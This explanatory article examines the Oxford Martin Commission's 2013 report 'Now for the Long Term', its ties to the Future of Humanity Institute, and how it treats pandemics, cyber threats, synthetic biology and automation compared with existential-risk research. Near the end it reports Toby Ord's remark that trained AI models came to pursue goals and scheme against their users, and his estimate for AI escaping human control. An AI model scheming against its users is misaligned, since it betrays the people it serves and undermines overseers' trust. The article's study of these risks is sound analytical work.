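# Emerging technologies and catastrophic risks in the Oxford Martin Commission's report "Now for the Long Term"

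## The Commission and its ties to Oxford's research on future technology

*Now for the Long Term* examines why governments and companies put off dealing with slow or distant problems, and what might get them to act sooner. The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, a group of 19 political, business and academic leaders, published it on 16 October 2013. Most of the report concerns climate change, poverty, public health, jobs and the reform of international institutions. It discusses new technology as one of several sources of change, with some attention to how that technology could go badly wrong.

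The Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research body at the University of Oxford, hosted the Commission and was also interested in human extinction. It provided the first funding for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group on humanity's long-term prospects, and later funded a programme on future technology that Bostrom also directed. There is little evidence that this research influenced the report.

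### Who sat on the Commission, and what they set out to explain

The Oxford Martin School set up the Commission in September 2012, according to its brochure *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, from about 2015. The members then spent a year on research and debate. Pascal Lamy, who ran the World Trade Organization until shortly before the report's launch, chaired the Commission. Ian Goldin, the School's director and an Oxford professor of globalisation and development, was vice-chair.

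The University of Oxford's launch notice, *Combating 'short-termism' in modern politics*, lists all the members. Six more came from politics and public office: Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile; Trevor Manuel, a South African minister; Liu He, a Chinese minister for economic affairs; Luiz Felipe Lampreia, a former foreign minister of Brazil; Jean-Claude Trichet, a former president of the European Central Bank; and Chris Patten, Chancellor of the University of Oxford. The members from business and the press were the consultant Roland Berger, the philanthropist Mo Ibrahim, Nandan Nilekani (once chief executive of the software firm Infosys), Lionel Barber of the *Financial Times* and Arianna Huffington of the *Huffington Post*. The Commission also included the economists Amartya Sen and Nicholas Stern, the public policy scholar Kishore Mahbubani, and Julia Marton-Lefèvre, head of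 the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The scientists were Peter Piot, who had led the United Nations' AIDS programme, and Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society. Nobody on the list did research on artificial intelligence or synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological parts or organisms).

The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations took as its subject short-termism, the habit of giving too much weight to near-term results over later ones. In an article for the launch, Lamy and Goldin blamed uncertainty about the future, daily pressures and the speed of change, which make it easy to live in what they called "the eternal present". The members wanted to describe the large changes under way, work out why action on them had slowed, and suggest practical remedies. The immediate prompt was the 2008 financial crisis. In the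 executive summary of *Now for the Long Term*, the members treat the slow recovery as a moment to think about preventing the next crisis, whatever form it takes.

The report has three parts. Part A, "Possible Futures", describes megatrends, the Commission's word for large, slow changes that shape many problems at once. It groups them under seven headings: demographics (large and ageing populations), mobility (the growth of cities and of the middle class), society (inequality and unemployment), geopolitics (shifts of power between states), sustainability (insecure supplies of resources), health (a changing burden of disease) and technology (the revolution in information and communications). Part B, "Responsible Futures", reviews past successes and failures of collective action, from the protection of the ozone layer to the financial crisis, and names five obstacles to change: outdated institutions,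 short time horizons, public mistrust, growing complexity and cultural bias. Part C, "Practical Futures", contains the recommendations, among them CyberEx, an early warning platform for cyber threats. The report is only 85 pages long but has 551 references, by Marien's count in *Book Reviews*. The School reported more than 800,000 downloads within four months.

### Catastrophic and existential risks

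Bostrom's field distinguishes between global catastrophic risks and existential risks, which people often confuse. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover, such as a pandemic that killed a large share of the world's population but left survivors able to rebuild. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A 2005 article by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark gives one of the stranger examples, in which a microscopic black hole sets off a breakdown of the vacuum state of space and leaves nothing to rebuild on.

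The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study from about 2013 on the influence of Bostrom's work, presents existential risks as a special class of global catastrophic risk. They differ from other global catastrophic risks in the possibility of recovery. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to the UK Parliament from a Cambridge research group, points out that existential risks allow no meaningful recovery and so, by definition, have no precedent in human history. One therefore can't estimate how often such an event happens by counting past cases. Bostrom and Tegmark argued that many earlier estimates had gone wrong in this way. Anyone able to examine the record must live in a place that has so far escaped destruction, so a clean record is less reassuring than it seems.

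The distinction between catastrophic and existential risk depends on how bad the outcome is, so the same hazard can be either. When FHI researchers addressed world leaders in 2017, the University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* listed pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing possible existential risks. The Cambridge group uses much the same hazards to illustrate catastrophes that need not be existential. The Commissioners could therefore write about pandemics at length without taking a position on extinction, which makes a shared list of dangers weak evidence of a shared view.

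### The School's money and the Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin, who funded this work, had made his name with books on computing, including *The Wired Society* in 1977. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to *The misfit prodigy*, an account of FHI that draws on interviews with its members, Martin was "blown away" when he heard Bostrom talk about existential risk. A small part of the gift went to start FHI. The rest of the School, called the James Martin 21st Century School until 2010, grew to more than 35 institutes and programmes on subjects from ageing to tidal power.

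In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, puts the School's first grant and its extensions at a modest £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In the early years the money supported Bostrom and three salaried researchers. Their job within the School was to look out for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes dealt with more specific ones. Goldin pressed all the institutes on policy. Sandberg recalls that good research was not enough under Goldin, and that a team also had to answer the "so what?" question of how its work could change anything.

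FHI had raised catastrophic risk with policy people well before the Commission existed. Martin attended its four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The day after the conference, FHI and the School's Policy Foresight Programme held a workshop on the policy implications, according to *Link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This is the nearest thing to a forerunner of the Commission in FHI's history, but it came four years too early to count as a contribution.

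According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School's direct funding of FHI ended in 2012, just as the Commission began work. The two remained connected because the money now came by another route.

### The Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology

In 2011 the School started a second venture under Bostrom, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, with a grant that ran until 2015. Sandberg counts this money as FHI's second major round of funding from the School, worth £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 plus £225,000 from a private donor. The two accounts give slightly different dates, but in both the School was funding FHI through the programme throughout the Commission's year. Sandberg estimates that 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the School.

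The programme's researchers tried to look thirty, forty or fifty years ahead. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* describes two levels of work. The researchers studied a few technologies in detail, chiefly machine superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities. They also made broader analyses of human enhancement, synthetic biology, biosecurity and surveillance. Both levels rested on more theoretical questions about how to predict the course of technical change and how to steer it so that people get the benefits and avoid the catastrophes. The team drew on fields including moral philosophy, computing, genomics, economics and neuroscience.

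Its output covered both existential risk and employment. Bostrom's paper on existential risk as a global priority was published in 2013, and his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The same grant also supported Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of how many jobs computers might take over, which is much closer to the worries about unemployment found throughout the Commission's report.

FHI was turning towards artificial intelligence in these years. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew too large to remain a chapter. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke. A second followed in Oxford in December 2012, three months after the School set up the Commission, and a third in September 2013, the month before the report came out. Commissioners who wanted to hear about advanced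 AI could have done so in Oxford.

FHI outlived the School's support by several years. *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and new donors followed. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second sum was about ten times what the School had provided directly between 2006 and 2012. FHI's staff grew to about 40. In 2017 it launched a programme on AI governance (the laws, standards, company commitments and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI). The programme left the university in 2021 and became an independent centre. FHI got on badly with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg mostly blames bureaucracy, though he concedes that FHI neglected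 university politics.

### Infections and cyber security

Two other groups at the School worked on dangers that the Commission also took up. The Institute for Emerging Infections, led by the mathematical biologist Angela McLean and the physician Rodney Phillips, combined laboratory work with modelling to learn how viruses evolve and infect people. Its premise was that nobody can prevent new infections from appearing, so it is more useful to understand how they spread and respond in time. In 2012 the School gave it new money for a different purpose, using genome sequencing to tailor treatments for chronic infections such as hepatitis C and HIV.

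The UK government funded the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, led by Sadie Creese, a professor of cyber security. Its staff were building a framework to show which measures against cyber attack work and why, so that governments and companies could use it to choose policies and investments. They looked at national policy and defence, everyday habits online, skills and law. In their executive summary, the Commissioners advise countries to "develop cybersecurity capacity", which is very close to the Centre's name. This may reflect the Centre's influence, or the phrase may just have been common in the field.

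### People in common

Goldin is the strongest personal link. He directed the School from September 2006 to September 2016, according to the Oxford Martin School's *'Now for the Long Term'* (2013), so he was responsible for Bostrom's programme while he was vice-chair of the Commission. He certainly knew what FHI did. The School's brochure of about 2015 also lists Lamy, Ibrahim, Marton-Lefèvre, Rees, Sen and Stern as members of its Advisory Council, but doesn't show which of them were already members in 2012.

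Rees is the only Commissioner with a personal stake in the study of extinction. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Sandberg dates to 2012 and describes as FHI's sibling. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director, and Bostrom served as an outside adviser. But the centre was barely running while the Commission sat. Open Philanthropy's (2013) notes from a conversation that September describe it as still in development, with a board, one employee and some grant applications. Rees could bring his long-standing personal concern to the Commission, but the centre had little research to offer yet.

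### Did the researchers contribute to the report?

The only sentence on the matter in the School's brochure says that the report draws on the "wide-ranging expertise of scholars associated with the Oxford Martin School". It names none of the more than 300 scholars the School had at the time. Many of them worked on ageing, migration, cities, food or climate, which match the seven megatrends much better than superintelligence does.

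Three accounts of FHI's advisory work do not connect it with the Commission. Sandberg's history covers the institute's dealings with the UK Parliament, the United Nations and several governments, but never mentions the Commission. The university's case study describes Bostrom's advisory work in detail, including an arms manufacturer and talking points for a meeting with G8 leaders. It does not mention the Commission either, though it may have gone to print before the report appeared. *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's review of its first ten years, presents the Commission as a flagship but does not list it among the bodies that FHI had advised.

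The lack of any mention is some evidence that Bostrom's group did not advise the Commission, since researchers who list their advice to insurers had every reason to list a panel that included a former president of Chile and a Nobel laureate. But they may not have thought an informal conversation with Goldin or his staff worth recording as advice, and Sandberg warns that his history is incomplete. The shared funding shows that the Commissioners had easy access to Bostrom's group, but none of these documents shows that they used it.

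James Martin, who paid for both, is also a simpler explanation for whatever the two have in common. He believed that this century could be humanity's best or its worst, and the Commissioners quote him to that effect in the opening paragraphs of their summary. Sandberg says this belief in a "make or break century" is why Martin and FHI got on so well. Martin died in 2013, the year the report came out.

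## What the report says about pandemics, cyber threats, synthetic biology and automation

"Now for the Long Term" gives these four subjects very unequal attention. It discusses infectious disease and cyber attack directly, and proposes a new institution to deal with cyber attack. Automation and engineered biology come up mostly as part of more general concerns about unemployment, biological warfare and the misuse of technology. All four fall under a broader argument about why people fail to prevent harm they can foresee, which the report develops more fully than its discussion of any single hazard.

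### Why foreseeable harm goes unprevented

"Now for the Long Term" starts from the argument that dense links of travel, trade and data spread a failure in one country to others sooner and by more routes, so no government can protect its people alone. According to Marien, whose review follows the report almost page by page, the Commissioners see many of the growing risks as consequences of success. The cheap flights and fast networks that have made people richer also carry viruses and malicious software. The executive summary, which the Catholic network ICMICA reprinted, lists growing complexity among the obstacles to change because problems can now escalate much faster than anyone can solve them.

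The Commissioners also think that ignorance rarely holds governments back. "We know a lot about the challenges," Lamy said at the launch, according to the Oxford Martin School. "What's missing is not the knowledge, it's the action." Part B gives examples. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, and in 2003 they adopted the first global public health treaty, on tobacco. But they achieved little at the Copenhagen climate talks of 2009, and they let fishing fleets deplete the oceans. People understood the damage reasonably well in all of these cases, so something other than knowledge must explain why only some of the efforts worked.

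The Commissioners attribute the failure to address long-term risks to incentives and old institutions. Elections and quarterly earnings targets push politicians and managers to focus on the short term. The world now has nearly four times as many states as in 1945, and international bodies designed in the last century struggle to get so many of them to agree.

One of the Commissioners' remedies concerns discounting, the practice of counting future costs and benefits for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, £1 million of damage a century from now counts for about £7,600 today, compared with about £370,000 at 1%. The choice of rate can decide whether a precaution looks worth paying for. Marien reports that they want lower rates, and want the people who set them to think harder about ethics, risk and the scale of possible damage. That would favour spending on precautions against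 rare disasters of any kind.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to predict which disaster comes next. A government that can act on a thirty-year problem is better prepared for a new virus or a hazard that nobody has identified yet.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Looking Past the Inbox* (2013), the political scientist Stewart Patrick praised the report but found it politically unrealistic. He thought the Commissioners shared a technocratic belief that governments disagree mainly because they lack the relevant knowledge, when their interests and values often conflict. He also pointed out that the word "sovereignty" never occurs in the report. His criticism about knowledge fits the report's recommendations better than its rhetoric. CyberEx, the statistics body Worldstat, the tax exchange and the proposed index of long-term performance would all work mainly by collecting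 and sharing information. The criticism seems unfair next to Lamy's remark, however, which is nearly the opposite of the belief Patrick describes.

### Pandemics

Marien's outline of the health megatrend lists non-communicable diseases such as diabetes and cancer first, then new and re-emerging infections, then dementia and mental illness. The Commissioners link the infections to slums, where they expect up to two billion people to live by 2030.

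The Commission's advice on these infections is fairly general. In the summary, it advises governments to repair weak public health systems, apply the practices they have already agreed on and work creatively with the pharmaceutical industry. This advice appears in Part A. The only recommendation in Part C specifically about health is Fit Cities, a network of cities against non-communicable disease. Commissioner Peter Piot wrote in HuffPost that mayors of cities with more than five million people would lead the network, which would both involve and regulate the food, drink and alcohol industries.

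There is a reasonable case for this choice. Piot points out that non-communicable diseases are the world's leading cause of death, and puts the cost of treating them over the next two decades at about $30 trillion. He adds that each 10% rise in these diseases is associated with 0.5% lower annual economic growth. They also develop slowly, which suits a report on short-termism. But ranking diseases by their present burden will nearly always put pandemics low on the list, because they kill few people in most years and a great many in a few. The Commissioners wanted leaders to look past current pressures, but their own health agenda largely follows the current death toll.

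Researchers at Oxford had a different emphasis when they discussed the report at a seminar that December. *Developing effective and equitable global health systems* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's account of the seminar, quotes Adrian Hill and Andrew Pollard, who jointly ran the School's vaccine programme. Hill named antibiotic resistance, a new flu pandemic and the difficulty of making and distributing vaccines on a large scale as major threats. Pollard worried that mutations could combine to produce a pandemic virus, and said that H7N9, a strain of bird flu, "isn't far off that". Neither man was speaking for the Commission. Hill said the report had put the unequal provision of health care around the world "right at the front".

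### Cyber threats and the CyberEx proposal

Cyber attack is the only one of the four subjects with its own recommendation. Marien first finds it under geopolitics, where the Commissioners note growing concern about cyber and biological warfare even as violence declines overall. They want governments to keep developing rules for both cybercrime and cyberwar. As a practical step, they propose CyberEx, which would serve governments, companies and individual users.

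Ian Brown, an internet security researcher who contributed to the report, gives the fullest explanation of how it might work in *Nations can no longer afford to go it alone on cyber-security* (Brown, 2013). In his account, interested governments and businesses would fund an exchange that collected and analysed data on attacks. Each member would contribute information and coordinate with the others when a threat crossed borders. The exchange would look for weaknesses in the global system, flag suspicious traffic and malicious software, and help members write technical standards. It would also help poorer countries improve their defences, since criminals can work from wherever protection is weakest.

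Brown argues for the exchange on the grounds that the existing data were bad. A 2011 study by the security firm Detica, published by the UK Cabinet Office, estimated that cybercrime cost the British economy £27 billion a year. A year later Ross Anderson and colleagues, working for the Ministry of Defence, put the figure closer to £12 billion. They also divided the losses differently between types of crime and parts of the economy. This difference matters more than the total, because a government that relied on the wrong study would focus its defences in the wrong places.

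Most of Brown's examples are of theft and fraud. Malicious software had got past a small British bakery's online banking security and taken £20,000, and the software company Adobe had lost data on nearly three million customers. Sharing information might well reduce these harms, but they are far from catastrophic. Brown describes the target as "common but high-risk cyber threats". An attack that shut down a country's power or water would be rarer, and records of past fraud would give little warning of it.

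Brown wanted the exchange to be open and accessible, but information about an unrepaired weakness is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Many of the likely members also had good reasons to keep quiet, since companies that report break-ins risk their reputations and governments hoard software flaws for their own spying. Patrick's complaint about competing interests therefore applies here. Brown acknowledged that talks with interested parties had only just started and that nobody had settled where the exchange would sit or who would run it.

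According to Marien, the Commission's examples of crises that prompted cooperation include one from computing, the Year 2000 Network, which dealt with the fear that older software would fail when the date changed to 2000. Marien says the threat proved overstated. But it is hard to tell afterwards whether a danger was always small or people fixed enough in time, which is a problem for anyone who argues for precautions.

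CyberEx seems to have lost momentum within a year. On the report's first anniversary, the Oxford Martin School's *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014) named four recommendations that the School was now pursuing with Commissioners and outside partners:

- **Worldstat:** statisticians met in Oxford in May 2014, and a working group was drafting a proposal for funders.
- **C20-C30-C40:** this coalition of countries, companies and cities on climate change had support from an existing network of large cities and from a business council, and the School was looking for governments to join.
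- **An index of long-term government:** the School was working out its scope and method with the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
- **Fit Cities:** Piot was leading talks with the Mayor of London, Boris Johnson, about hosting a meeting of mayors.

CyberEx is not on the list, although the School was taking forward the other two "creative coalitions" the Commissioners had proposed. The School gave no reason for the omission, but it may have left CyberEx out because it already had another outlet for the subject. The programme for the Oxford Martin School's *Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre Opening and Inaugural Conference* (2013) shows that a British minister opened that centre on 25 November 2013, less than six weeks after the report came out. The centre's work on national defences overlapped with what Brown had hoped CyberEx would do for poorer countries, but as a research centre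 it could not replace a live warning service.

None of the four surviving projects dealt directly with pandemics, cyber attacks, synthetic biology or automation. The index was the most relevant, because a country that governed well for the long term might also prepare better for disasters. In October 2014, however, the index was still only under discussion.

### Synthetic biology

Neither the executive summary nor Marien's detailed outline of the report mentions synthetic biology or artificial intelligence. The summary's technology megatrend covers only information and communications.

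Besides the remark on biological warfare, *Now for the Long Term* warns in its introduction of the potentially devastating results of new technologies, whether people misuse them deliberately or by accident. Including accidents is important for synthetic biology. If researchers can build an organism from a written DNA sequence, a careless laboratory could do great harm, as could a hostile government with a secret weapons programme. Treaties between governments would cover only part of that danger.

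Despite this warning, the Commission's agenda contains nothing specific to biology, such as rules for laboratories or for companies that make DNA to order. Its general recommendations, such as the one for independent institutions that work over decades, could apply to biology, but the report does not make that connection.

Most of what *Now for the Long Term* says about technology concerns things that people already used in 2013. It says that the internet connects the world and worsens inequality, and that energy and transport suffer from "technological lock-in", where so much depends on fossil fuels that better alternatives struggle to replace them. The report calls technical change "an accelerating race into the unknown" but says little about what that unknown might contain. By contrast, Bostrom's programme at the Oxford Martin School included detailed study of machine superintelligence,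 which did not yet exist.

### Automation and the 47% estimate

Employment is a major concern of the report, which counts a third of the world's labour force as poor or unemployed. It makes a separate recommendation for young people, that countries offer "youth guarantees", programmes of work or training open to everyone between about 15 and 29, modelled on schemes in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The aim is to get people from education into work before long unemployment does lasting damage. This was a natural response to the financial crisis, which had hit the young hard, but it would do less for older workers who lose their jobs to automation.

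In September 2013, a month before the report, the School released a study of that problem, a working paper called *The Future of Employment*. Frey and Osborne (2013), an economist and a machine learning specialist, asked how many American jobs computers might be able to do. Working with other machine learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand as either fully automatable or not. They then used official descriptions of each occupation's requirements to pick nine features they thought would be hard to automate, which involved handling objects in awkward settings, creativity, or social skills such as persuasion and care. They trained a statistical model on the features and labels of those 70 occupations, then used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in the study.

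Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%, and about 47% of American workers were in such occupations. They also found that the risk fell sharply as wages and education rose, so the workers most at risk had the fewest resources to cope with losing their jobs.

The figure is an estimate of what might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs would be lost, which also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and the new work that appears in the meantime. Even the Oxford Martin School (2019) later blurred this distinction, calling the finding a "startling prediction" about the future of work in an article on its research.

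The main methodological criticism is that Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while technology usually takes over particular tasks. Software that handles invoices may give a bookkeeper more time for clients rather than eliminate the job, so counting the entire occupation as at risk overstates the loss. Naked Capitalism's *Technology Displacing Jobs*, which applies their probabilities to the European Union, notes that Frey and Osborne acknowledged this problem. Applying American scores to European job categories also assumes that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. The method also depends heavily on the researchers' first 70 judgements. If they were too optimistic about machines, the model would have carried that error over to the other 632 occupations.

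The study still became far better known than most academic papers. In its submission to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, Oxford credits it with reviving a worldwide debate on automation. The study did not appear in a journal until 2017.

The 47% figure appears in neither the Commission's executive summary nor Marien's review, perhaps because the paper came out when the report must have been nearly finished. Goldin presumably knew of the work, since he directed the school that funded it. But the summary lists unemployment under society and computers under technology, and does not connect them.

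### What Piot and Rees said for themselves

Two Commissioners went further in public than the agenda they had signed. Piot, who helped to discover the Ebola virus in 1976, wrote in his HuffPost article that the danger of a "population-crippling pandemic remains very real". He expected the threat to grow because of spreading slums, resistance to antimicrobial drugs, newly emerging viruses and bioterrorism. He wanted governments to implement the 2005 International Health Regulations, which set out their duties in an outbreak, much more fully at home and across borders. He also suggested that the World Health Organization set up regional rapid response teams, linked to the networks that monitor social media and local rumours for early signs of disease. Neither idea is in the summary's agenda, and a year later Piot was leading the recommendation on chronic disease.

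In *Our final century*, a filmed interview with TalkWorks for a 2013 series carried by the website openDemocracy, Rees warned of a major catastrophe from the misuse of developing technologies "by 'error or terror'". He was particularly concerned that these technologies give a small group, or even one person, the power to do severe and perhaps global damage. The Commission's report also refers to accidental or deliberate misuse, in milder words. That line may well be his contribution, though the Commissioners signed the text together. Two days before the launch, Rees (2013), in *We must guard against global catastrophes*, a short video for the School, urged society to prepare for the risks of an interconnected world.

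Very few people were studying such dangers at the time. Bostrom told Gizmodo that the new Cambridge centre, if it went ahead, might increase humanity's total effort to secure its long-term future by about a fifth.

After the report, Rees said in a talk printed in the New Statesman (2014) that the hazards humans create for themselves "now loom far larger" than natural ones. He admitted that the subject was well outside his expertise, and said he was speaking as a "citizen scientist" and a worried member of the human race.

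## How existential-risk research and AI governance treat the same technologies

The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations recommended that nobody discount future people simply "because they are born tomorrow and not today", and Lamy and Goldin wanted to remove "discrimination against future generations" from the way governments weigh costs. Bostrom and his colleagues, who studied extinction at Oxford, shared this moral principle but drew much stronger conclusions about which dangers deserve attention.

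### What follows from counting future people equally

A discount rate usually has two parts, as the research centre CETEx explains in *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*. Pure time preference gives a benefit less weight just because it comes later. The wealth effect gives it less weight because future people are expected to be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. That makes sense for money, but it doesn't imply that a richer person's death matters less. CETEx recommends that the British government set pure time preference to zero, as the Commission's principle seems to require.

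If a government discounts at 3% a year for time alone, a death 100 years from now has a weight of 1/1.03^100, or about one nineteenth of a death today. A death 500 years from now counts for less than one two-millionth. At a rate of zero, both count in full.

Still, one respectable reason to keep a very small rate of pure time preference is that something may kill everyone before the future people are born. Nicholas Stern, one of the Commissioners, had used this reasoning in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. He set the rate at 0.1% a year to allow for extinction, or nearly a 10% chance per century. So a member of the Commission had already put a number on extinction, though only as a technical assumption in a study of climate change.

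Giving future people equal weight doesn't by itself make preventing extinction a priority. A government that does so knows how to weigh harm to people who will be alive in a century, but must still decide whether it is a loss if nobody is alive then. One can argue for preventing extinction without answering that question. About 8 billion people are alive now, so cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, saves 8 million lives in expectation. That is, the effort has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise changes nothing. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, makes the same calculation to explain why even a small contribution to AI safety would be worthwhile.

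The Commission's summary contains no calculation like this. Seven months before the Commission reported, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) had taken the argument much further by also counting people who could live in the future. His manuscript lists the Oxford Martin School as one of his affiliations. A low estimate, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite in *Democratising Risk*, their critique of the field, is 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom's higher estimates, which include simulated minds, make the value far larger. He concludes that people who want to do good should usually follow "maxipok", his rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

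If only living people count, preventing extinction has to compete with other good causes, and a vaccine programme certain to save 9 million lives would beat the 0.1-point reduction in extinction risk. In Bostrom's version, the size of the future population means that hardly any other cause can compete. His version also requires the premise that a good life which never happens is a loss, which the Commissioners never adopted.

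### How the rankings differ

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked on the School's future technology programme, published the field's best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The estimates are his personal judgements. He gave natural pandemics 1 in 10,000 and engineered ones 1 in 30, figures he discussed in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). He gave AI that escapes human control 1 in 10, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. His total for all risks, 1 in 6, covers every kind of existential catastrophe, though newspapers often report it as the chance of extinction alone.

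This almost reverses the Commission's order. Diabetes and cancer, which came first in its health agenda, aren't on Ord's list, because they could kill enormous numbers of people without threatening humanity's future. The Commission recommends a coalition for climate change, but Ord thinks climate change is a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks engineered diseases are over 300 times more dangerous than natural ones. The Commission's advice about public health systems would help against both, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen.

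In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his risk estimates had changed much. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, so only a large change would show. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the worst emissions scenario now looked unlikely and partly because climate scientists had narrowed their range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. He thought nuclear risk had risen.

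Ord saw no clear direction in the risks from pandemics and AI. Vaccine development had become much faster, but language models might help more people make a biological weapon. These models had also been trained on so much human writing that the main problem now seemed to be making an AI care about human values rather than teaching it about them. At first, Ord took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions. But in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, he discussed how further training had led models to pursue goals and even to scheme against their users.

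Other estimates vary widely. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Commissioner Martin Rees has given the same odds for collapse or extinction by 2100, but his estimate covers more causes and includes an outcome milder than extinction. The economist and journalist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when the question is too tangled to think through.

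The argument from 8 million lives survives Harford's objection fairly well, though he has a point. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves the same number of expected lives whether the risk starts at 10% or at 50%. The starting figure matters more if the true risk is tiny, because nobody can take 0.1 points off a risk of 0.01%. Much therefore depends on whether the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are sound. By Ord's figures, AI accounts for more than half of all existential risk this century, so the estimated total would be much lower if those arguments failed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws this conclusion and adds that doubts about AI extinction would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

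### What the researchers asked governments to do

Bostrom, Ord and five colleagues wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief published eleven months after the Commission's report. It covers synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), home manufacturing of weapons, and AI as capable as a human in all areas.

Like the Commission, they blame governments' neglect of these dangers on short electoral cycles and future people's lack of a vote. They add two economic reasons. Protection against a global catastrophe benefits every country, including those that pay nothing for it, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. The cost of regulation also falls on a few industries, which have strong reason to lobby against it, while the benefits are spread across many people and hard to see.

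They also made an economic case that works at an ordinary discount rate. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. At a 3% rate with no growth, all future output had a present value of a little over $2,000 trillion. They assumed a 10% chance over the century, or 0.1% a year, of a technological catastrophe that would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is at least $200 billion a year. The weakest input is the 10%, which came from a survey of people at FHI's own 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, who presumably worried about the subject more than most. But even at a hundredth of that risk, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year.

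Their proposals are much more specific than the Commission's one new institution for cyber threats:

- Companies that make DNA to order would screen every order for dangerous sequences, check the customer's identity and keep records.
- Researchers in especially dangerous fields would register on a central database, and scientists could report safety concerns anonymously to a government office.
- Research institutes would have to insure themselves against a catastrophic accident.
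- Governments would fund vaccines and drugs that scientists could adapt quickly to new diseases, along with detection systems at ports.
- AI developers would get subsidies for safe virtual environments in which to test new systems.
- Governments would add these dangers to their risk registers and commission an independent review, on the model of Stern's review of climate change.

DNA screening is cheap and targets the danger directly, but a terrorist could order from a company or country that doesn't screen, and according to the brief, a single non-compliant country could cause severe problems. Insurance would make reckless research more expensive, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed a billion people, so premiums would reflect only the risk of smaller accidents.

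FHI's 2017 report on governance, which the Finnish foreign ministry supported, was closer to the Commission's approach. According to the University of Oxford, the researchers interviewed experts and recommended that countries plan together for the worst pandemics, including deliberately engineered ones, and agree on rules for geoengineering research. They also recommended that countries formally recognise the value of preserving humanity's future, perhaps through a declaration or commitments in international law. The recommendations do not cover AI, although FHI was launching its AI governance programme that year.

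In *Future Proof*, written in the aftermath of Covid-19, Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) listed actions that the UK government could take within twelve months, including appointing a chief risk officer, making screening of DNA orders compulsory and banning AI in the command of nuclear weapons. They argued that a budget in the tens of millions of pounds, which they called insignificant within a government spending review, would achieve a great deal. By their figures, the pandemic had cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. The proposed spending would pay for itself even if it cut the chance of another loss on that scale by only a small fraction of a percentage point.

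### AI governance in late 2026

Governments hardly concerned themselves with AI governance when the Commission met. Ord dates the change to October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Ord was struck by how fast an academic worry had become a respectable political position.

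Company safety frameworks are one of four instruments that illustrate current governance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that names dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out serious cyber attacks. Staff test new models for these capabilities, and a model that has them needs stronger safeguards before release. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. But the frameworks connect subjects that the Commission kept apart, because they treat engineered disease and cyber attack partly as threats that AI could make easier to carry out.

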